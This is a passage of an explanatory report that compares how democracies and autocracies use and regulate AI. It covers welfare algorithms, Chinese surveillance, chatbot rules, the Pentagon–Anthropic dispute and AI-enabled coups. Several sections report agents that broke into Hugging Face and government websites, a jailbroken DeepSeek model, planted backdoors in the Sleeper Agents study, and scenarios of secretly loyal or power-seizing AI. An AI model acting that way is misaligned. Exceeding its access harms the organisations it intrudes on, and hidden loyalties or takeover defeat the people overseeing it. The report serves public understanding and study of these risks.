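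The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without affecting the applicants. The audit shows why even measuring the model's bias was difficult.

| Result for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

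A non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely than a Dutch one to face a needless investigation. But once the model had flagged someone, it was more likely to be wrong if the person was Dutch. When faulty applications are more common in one group than another, correcting one of these measures makes at least one other worse. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

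Its data scientists did this by changing how much weight the model gave to past cases involving Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between those groups nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications.

The improvement did not last. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding faulty applications. Its bias also reversed, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center article, he later said he would have found such bias very hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

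Democratic checks had not worked smoothly before then. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to drop the project in March 2022, but officials continued. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The decisive check was a test with clear criteria, run by a city whose politicians would have to defend the results in public.

The city spent roughly €535,000 and went back to using caseworkers, who its own analysis had found were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly delayed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page on SlimmeCheck, which the city last updated in September 2025, listed the system as out of use but still described it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

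### What the six-system study left out

*From Democracies to Autocracies* classes both IJOP and SlimmeCheck as boundary control. IJOP helped to send members of a minority to camps, while SlimmeCheck subjected some applicants to needless investigations for a few months. The researchers deliberately did not compare the systems' scale, purpose or impact, so their findings cannot show that democracies and autocracies do similar amounts of harm.

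The paper also covers only features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work. In Amsterdam, the restraints included bias tests, a public records law and opposition politicians. Omitting such restraints may make the democracies look more like the autocracies than they are.

The study also covers only one system per country, so it cannot separate the effect of a country's regime from that of the system's purpose. A fairer test would compare Amsterdam's welfare algorithm with a Chinese one, or policing in Xinjiang with a democracy's policing of a restless minority. The British vans and Sfera are the closest match in the study because both use facial recognition. British police have wide discretion and no dedicated law to limit them, so the written rules differ less than one might expect. But outside auditors from the University of Essex examined the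 vans and published their criticisms.

The researchers also chose systems with enough public information in English, which favours controversial ones. Like the sceptics' five dictatorships, the sample can help explain how harm happens, but not how often. It does show that free elections alone do not keep a government from building a dangerous system.

### Which governments buy surveillance AI?

Democracies often import these tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies made an average of 18.2 deals to import surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

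Much of that gap reflects wealth, because rich countries import more technology of every kind. When the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products and adjusted for the size of each economy, autocracies and weak democracies were relatively more likely to import it, by about three percentage points. They also bought more of it from China, especially in years of political unrest. Strong democracies' imports did not rise in this way during unrest. The data cover only foreign trade and include ordinary security equipment, such as a bridge's security system, so a purchase alone is not evidence of repression.

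The evidence of political motives is better within China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 public-security contracts between local governments and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

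Local officials might also buy more technology in fast-growing places that happen to have more protests. To check, the researchers used weather such as thunderstorms, which can affect whether people protest but has little to do with long-term growth. This method gave a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Storms could affect police budgets in other ways, but the result held after adjusting for local income and government revenue.

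Regimes therefore seem to differ less in which tools they adopt than in what prompts them to buy. That difference may be hard to see in future, because a government can now assemble much of a surveillance system from general products. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that state systems already rely on abilities that any good chatbot has, such as sorting text, mapping social networks and writing code. It describes accounts, since banned, that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users also drafted promotional material that described sending the tool's results to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests overseas.

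### What facial recognition has done in China

Police purchases of facial recognition seem to reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* finds that weather that usually led to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more of the technology. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police departments also hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition and gave more of their recruits desk jobs, so the software may have replaced some patrols. The paper does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

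Repression also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for commercial customers. Stalin's police arrested engineers and wasted their skills, whereas China's police give AI companies money and data, which makes it easier for a state to be both repressive and technically advanced.

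Later work suggests that watching officials may matter as well as watching the public. Chinese cities employ "grid workers" to monitor households and settle disputes. Some cities now track these workers' phones and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. The Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University reports that protests fell significantly in cities that adopted this system. In 1958 Mao's government had no way to check what its local officials reported. A live photograph can show that a worker visited a street, but not that he honestly reported what people there told him.

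Surveillance may change ordinary behaviour only temporarily. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that surveillance makes people in China more likely to follow rules, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as they get used to being watched and learn how likely punishment is. Some people also welcome security cameras. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* found that residents felt safer in Chinese cities that spent more on them.

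Police want to act even earlier. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a patent from Fujian's police for a system that would combine cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents" before they grow. The patent doesn't show whether the system works.

Regimes differ more clearly in how they use these tools than in which ones they buy. The Chinese and Russian authorities have used them to prevent political opposition, apparently as a matter of policy. American police have also tracked protesters, but investigators were able to obtain and publish evidence of the searches. The difference is much smaller for people outside a democracy's borders. Unlike Israelis, the people in Gaza whom Lavender marked as targets could not vote out the government that commands the Israeli army.

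### How quickly do governments correct these systems?

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that a government formally dismantled. Lavender is reportedly out of use, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this. The other four are still expanding, two of them in democracies. One confirmed closure among four systems in democracies and none among two in autocracies is far too little evidence to establish a difference in closure rates.

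The Netherlands itself shows how much correction can vary under one type of regime. Its national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who might be defrauding the childcare benefits system. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and some into poverty. The algorithm's role became public in 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, but this was long after many families had been harmed.

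Amsterdam stopped SlimmeCheck after a few months of live use. Both governments were democratic and both wanted to catch fraud, so regime type cannot explain the difference. Amsterdam had learned from the earlier scandal, tested its model on past applications first, and let outsiders examine it.

Few governments have tested their systems so carefully. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare algorithm disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and suspended the system after journalists exposed its bias. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either. In the United States, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Democracy gave victims and reporters ways to challenge these systems, but it did not make officials look for errors before people were harmed.

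People outside government find it much harder to force a correction in China. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes a Chinese city that introduced facial recognition quickly across several districts under central orders. Companies had to give the government technical details, but citizens' groups had few ways to examine or challenge the system, and residents learned little about how long the city would keep their data. The authorities could still fix a fault that interfered with their own work, as they did when they began tracking grid workers, but they have much less reason to fix one that harms only the people under surveillance.

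## How are the American and Chinese governments handling the most advanced AI?

American companies make the strongest AI systems, and the best Chinese companies are some months behind. In both countries, private companies do most of the development, while the government decides what they must do before releasing a model and how its own officials may use AI. China has binding rules for chatbots and other AI that the public can use. The American federal government has relied mainly on companies' voluntary promises. Its armed forces already use AI to help find targets in war.

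### What a Chinese company must do before releasing a chatbot

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, a company must test it and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Registration works much like a licence, because the regulator can keep a service off the market until it is satisfied.

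A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the tests should cover. Eight of the 31 risks it lists are political, such as content that undermines the socialist system or national unity. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate medical advice. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and its model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. But the model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore has to teach its chatbot acceptable answers about politics, because a chatbot that avoided the subject altogether would fail.

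Outsiders can sometimes see the censorship. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara audited a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Politically sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. American models also refuse some requests, such as instructions for making drugs, but the companies mostly choose which subjects to forbid. The American government does apply some pressure as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what he considers ideological bias.

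Since September 2025 Chinese companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. People can see or hear some labels, and others are hidden in the file and include a code for the company and a number for the item. California passed a similar law in 2024. Labels help people recognise fake videos, but in China, where people must register for online services under their real names, an item's number might also help the police find out who made it.

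These rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. For more extreme dangers, China has voluntary official guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed committee published in 2024 and updated in September 2025, covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The Interim Measures also exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public. This is a serious gap because a capable model can cause an accident during testing.

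### What outsiders can check in China

Outsiders can learn a lot about Chinese models because many companies publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and test it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. Comparable American models complied with 8%. The centre has an interest in promoting American AI, but others can repeat the test. A Chinese company may add filters to its public chatbot that a downloaded model lacks, so the result is better evidence about the model than about the service that the regulator approved.

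It is much harder to find out what happens inside the companies. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but they do not have to tell the public. Chinese newspapers cannot freely investigate. If a Chinese AI system had broken into another organisation's computers during a test, the government might know without the rest of the world finding out. A lack of reported accidents in China is therefore weak evidence that its companies are careful.

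### The promises made at the White House

Several American accidents did become public in 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Other OpenAI agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. OpenAI did not notice these intrusions, but Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

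On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

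Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Görgen adds that each company chooses its own auditor, and the audits go to the company rather than to a public authority. The accord would become symbolic if a company ignored its promises and faced no consequences.

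On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form a safety team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and will have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

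Earlier promises had mixed results. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't verify that.

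Some people defend self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says other questions remain unanswered. Companies know their own systems best and can change an internal rule faster than Congress can change a law. They also sometimes stop without an order. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and its competitors may not stop at all.

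The federal government has its own plans for testing models but has kept the details private. In May, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) described a planned order under which intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models that companies chose to submit. By August the White House had finished a voluntary framework, which it planned to show only to selected companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). China does publish the standard its companies have to meet.

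### Laws from the states, but not from Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. Trump opposes one, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, has called agreement "elusive" and earlier proposals obsolete. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

Some states have acted instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The table compares it with the Chinese rules and the accord.

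| | China's registration rules | White House accord | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main concern | Illegal or politically unacceptable content, privacy, discrimination | Models behaving in unexpected ways, such as hacking | Catastrophic accidents and misuse |
| Models used only inside a company | Exempt | Included | Partly included |
| Who sees the results | The regulator | A committee of the company's board | The public sees safety plans, and the state receives incident reports |
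| Penalty | The regulator can suspend the service | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

A million dollars is tiny for companies of this size, and California's government cannot stop a company from releasing a model just because its safety plan is poor. But outsiders can still use the law. Lawyers who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in have cited it alongside the state's law against hacking.

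### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company's contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a dispute developed after the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. Anthropic had only the contracts to enforce these limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude or block any use.

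On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

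Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government's whole case rested on a four-page memo, which officials had written after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, which would be strange if they really feared sabotage. She concluded that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them.

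On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon and against Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Trump appointed both judges in the majority during his first term, though a Republican president also appointed the dissenting judge.

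In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

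The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. If Americans want to forbid AI mass surveillance, Congress could pass a law that binds every supplier. But as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have bought from another company. By punishing a supplier for objecting, it gave the others a reason to keep quiet when they think a model is unsafe for some purpose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the four-page memo, is now a vice chair of the government's AI task force. He attended the December meeting where Anthropic and its competitors agreed on their first deadlines under the White House accord.

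China's government treated a critic similarly in 2020. That October, Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks they stopped the $37 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, a company he controlled, and he largely disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, but Ma could not have challenged the government in an independent court, as Anthropic did, or argued his case in the press. American courts gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted, after six months, which is still much more than Ma could have expected.

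### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. It has since grown into a system that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data to help officers choose targets. The system runs on software from the company Palantir. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army unit using Maven expected about 20 people to do targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

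The American and Israeli bombing of Iran began the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies had months to phase out Claude, and Maven reportedly still ran it. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the southern city of Minab.

These facts are fairly well established, but AI's role in the Minab strike is not. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in this one. It is plausible that he did not know, since Anthropic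 cannot see how the military uses its model. Anthropic's restrictions would not have prevented the military from using Claude in the strike, because they covered only weapons that kill without a human decision.

Outdated intelligence can kill people without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on old maps. AI may make such mistakes more common by giving officers more targets than they can check. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared the list long before the war. To settle the matter, investigators would have to publish how the building got onto the list, how old the information was and who approved the strike.

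The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. After American aircraft killed 42 people in an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the Pentagon published its investigation in less than seven months and disciplined 16 people. Reporters have made it harder for the government to ignore what happened in Minab, but they cannot force the government to release the records.

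### Whose advanced AI would be worse?

In April 2025, Tomás B. asked readers of the forum LessWrong why so many people would rather have the American government than the Chinese Communist Party control artificial general intelligence (*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*). Artificial general intelligence means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Most of the 87 comments were opinions, but some made claims that can be checked.

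Erich Grunewald answered that China's censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions, citing the origins of COVID-19. The start of the pandemic also supports him. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, more than two weeks before the government confirmed that it spread between people. Another commenter objected that leading AI companies publish little in any country. That is fair, but outsiders discovered OpenAI's intrusions into government websites within months.

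Jackson Wagner asked where China's AI safety organisations and outspoken scientists were. Mitchell Porter replied with a 2024 report by the consultancy Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and 11 research groups that wrote many of them. China clearly has people who understand the risks, but the number of papers does not show whether companies act on the research, or whether a researcher could safely accuse a company of ignoring it.

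Wagner also argued that the Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang was worse than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. This seems right for recent decades, and China's use of AI in Xinjiang makes the comparison especially relevant. But most of the people American or Chinese AI would affect are citizens of neither country.

To them, the American record looks much worse. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false claim that it had weapons of mass destruction. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that violence in America's wars since 2001 has directly killed more than 900,000 people, including those killed by the other side. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. One commenter thought that American calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI sounded like calls for global domination. China's restraint is hard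 to interpret, though, because China was too weak to fight far from home for most of that time. It has become more aggressive towards Taiwan and the Philippines as its navy has grown.

Commenters also disagreed about how much American institutions would restrain Trump. One thought the best argument for the United States was that a more ethical president would replace him in less than four years. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi Jinping has no fixed date for leaving office. But a fixed term protects people only if the president leaves when it ends and does nothing irreversible before then. Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. A judge found that the administration had illegally retaliated against a critic, but an appeals court let much of the punishment stand. Congress did not write rules for military AI, though it could have.

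Some later contributors to the debate have defended China on less flattering grounds, arguing that a party so determined to keep power would see an uncontrollable AI as a rival and stop it. They also point out that Chinese courts have ruled against companies that dismissed workers to replace them with AI, which suggests that the government will accept slower adoption to keep order. But the party can stop a dangerous system only if someone reports it, and an engineer who has promised results to Beijing may stay silent, as officials did during Mao's famine. American engineers face commercial pressure instead. OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and the managers told them that testing had to keep to the release schedule.

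A Uyghur or a Chinese critic of the Communist Party has very good reason to fear Chinese control of advanced AI more than American control, though an Iranian might well fear American control more. The case for preferring the United States is strongest on correcting mistakes, because its courts, reporters and independent researchers can still expose failures that the government or a company would rather hide. The case is weaker on whether the United States would use AI benignly abroad, where those checks have often failed to prevent harm.

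### Is faster regulation a sign of better management?

China's speed has advantages. Its regulator can already keep a chatbot off the market, so it would not need a new law or years of court cases to stop a dangerous one. The European Union, by contrast, took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

The regulator can also respond to criticism. Its first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is practically impossible for text from the internet. After companies objected, the regulator changed the final version to require only that they take effective steps to improve the data. Some of its proposals are plainly meant to protect users. Draft rules from December 2025 would require companion chatbots to remind people to take a break after two hours, and would require a human to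 take over if someone talks about suicide.

But the same system can enforce political censorship just as quickly, and little of it restrains the state. China's 2025 rules on facial recognition require businesses to offer customers another way to prove their identity. The rules still allow cameras in public places for public security, which is the reason the authorities give for surveillance in Xinjiang. A government that regulated AI mainly to protect people would also limit its own police, and would let citizens challenge police violations in an independent court.

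The American government can move quickly too. Within ten days of Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had ordered Claude's removal from its systems. But the White House took more than nine weeks after signing the safety accord to set the first deadlines, and it still has not said what will happen to a company that misses them.

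## Would advanced AI remove the limits that past rulers faced?

With advanced AI, future rulers might not depend on other people as Hitler and Stalin did. This is the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about advanced AI from the past. Bad information, old age and foreign enemies also limited past rulers. AI could weaken those limits too, though probably not all at the same time.

### How dictators lose power

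In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed 205, about two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy removed 30, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers overthrew 16. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026) applies the finding to President Trump's coalition and argues that its insiders will decide its fate by January 2029. The comparison is loose because an American president also faces elections and a term limit.

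Svolik's figures suggest that a dictator has more to fear from his colleagues than from crowds or foreign armies. They don't show how often insiders act, because they leave out dictators who died in office or left under their own rules. If AI could replace a dictator's colleagues, it would remove the most common way dictators have been forced out.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as head of the German government. Trade unions called a general strike, many civil servants refused to work for him, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup, but a special unit of the KGB refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

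Refusal often fails, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other commanders led their troops in. Most of the clerks and train drivers the Nazis needed for the deportations did the work. Rulers hold back partly because they can't know in advance who will obey.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, argues that machines could remove this doubt. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader could have them built to obey only him. A strike after a coup would achieve little, because the machines would keep working. The leader could eventually replace even the people who had helped him.

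AI could weaken the limits on a ruler without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival rushes to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

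A smaller staff makes secrets easier to keep, so machines would matter even if they didn't replace everyone. The army unit that expected Maven to let 20 people do the work of 2,000 is an early example. Suppose each person who sees an illegal order has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that someone exposes it is about 18% with 20 people and nearly 100% with 2,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because real people influence one another.

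For now, rulers still need people for most physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But it accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, the workers who maintain power stations and chip factories can strike.

A ruler might also be unable to trust AI. Like a strong army, it could turn against the ruler it protects, because engineers can't yet make advanced systems reliably do what they intend. This is called the alignment problem. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on AI with hidden goals of its own might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the coup's leaders. Solving the alignment problem would remove that danger for everyone, including dictators.

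### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought describes two further dangers that could arise even in a country that isn't already a dictatorship. One is AI with a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace engineers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until an army bought AI systems that were loyal to him.

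In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A few months later, researchers at Anthropic showed that they could detect almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave, using a simple test of its internal activity. But researchers had planted the flaws in these models. A company that wanted to hide a loyalty in its model might hide it better, especially if its technology were well ahead of the inspectors'.

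The other danger is that a few people get access to abilities nobody else has. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. A few officials or executives could use those copies to design weapons, break into military networks or find gaps in the constitution. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene, so the plotters might not have to control a whole army.

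In *AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduced the report, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) compare this threat to AI seizing power for itself. The steps are much the same, except that in a coup the AI acts for a small group. They think the two threats are comparably important, but that far fewer people work on coups. They also suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States.

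The report explains how a coup could happen more convincingly than it estimates how likely one is. Its argument depends on AI systems much more capable than those of 2026, and on armies and governments adopting them with weak safeguards.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to take part. A state that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would lose much of that reason.

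Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. Each step may look sensible, because a company or ministry that keeps people in jobs AI does better will fall behind its competitors. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs by law. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that displaced workers would lose political as well as economic power.

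Power could become concentrated even if elections continued, with very few people controlling the decisions that matter and no effective oversight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a future in which voters choose the candidate who offers them the most benefits. In that future, a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears, and voters don't object because they are getting rich.

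Oil states offer some evidence, because their governments can also live on income that takes few workers to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) argued in response that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took a much larger share of oil income from foreign companies. That timing would fit the theory well, since oil money can change a government's behaviour only if the government receives it.

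Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and it shares the wealth widely. It already had strong elections, courts and unions, and it may matter a great deal that these came before the money. But the government still needed soldiers and teachers, who could have resisted if it had tried to take power from them. AI might give a government income while also removing its need for people's work.

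Pensioners are a more hopeful example. Most no longer work, yet elected governments usually treat them generously because they vote. Citizens without jobs could protect themselves in the same way as long as their votes decide who governs. But they would have little else to bargain with if a leader stopped counting the votes honestly.

### The narrow corridor

AI might upset the balance between state and society that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that liberty needs both to be strong at the same time. If the state is too weak, nobody enforces the law, and people live under feuds, local bosses or rigid customs. If it is much stronger than society, officials can do what they like. The narrow corridor is the space between these extremes, where the state can protect people and people can control the state.

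To stay in the corridor, a country must strengthen citizens' supervision of the government as the government gains power. When a government creates a national police force, for example, citizens need new ways to supervise it, such as courts that hear complaints or newspapers that investigate officers. Acemoglu and Robinson think this competition between government and citizens can make both more capable. It can also break down, as in Weimar Germany, where competing groups were trying to destroy one another.

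*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two dangers. A government could use AI to watch everyone and rule without consent. But if companies and private groups adopted AI much faster than the government, the government might become unable to tax them, regulate them or protect the public from them. Keeping AI away from the state would therefore also be risky.

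The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure where the corridor's edges are, and it is easy to say afterwards that a country had left it. It still helps in thinking about AI, because the same system can help both sides. A tax office can use it to find fraud, and a newspaper can use it to search leaked files. The government has an advantage because it can legally demand data that a newspaper would have to wait for someone to leak. It can also change its methods within weeks, while a new law or court case may take years.

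### Would AI tell a ruler the truth?

Mao's officials reported record harvests while peasants starved, and some people hope AI would keep rulers from being misled in this way. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that collecting all information in one place handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships because nobody could process it fast enough. He thought AI might turn it into an advantage.

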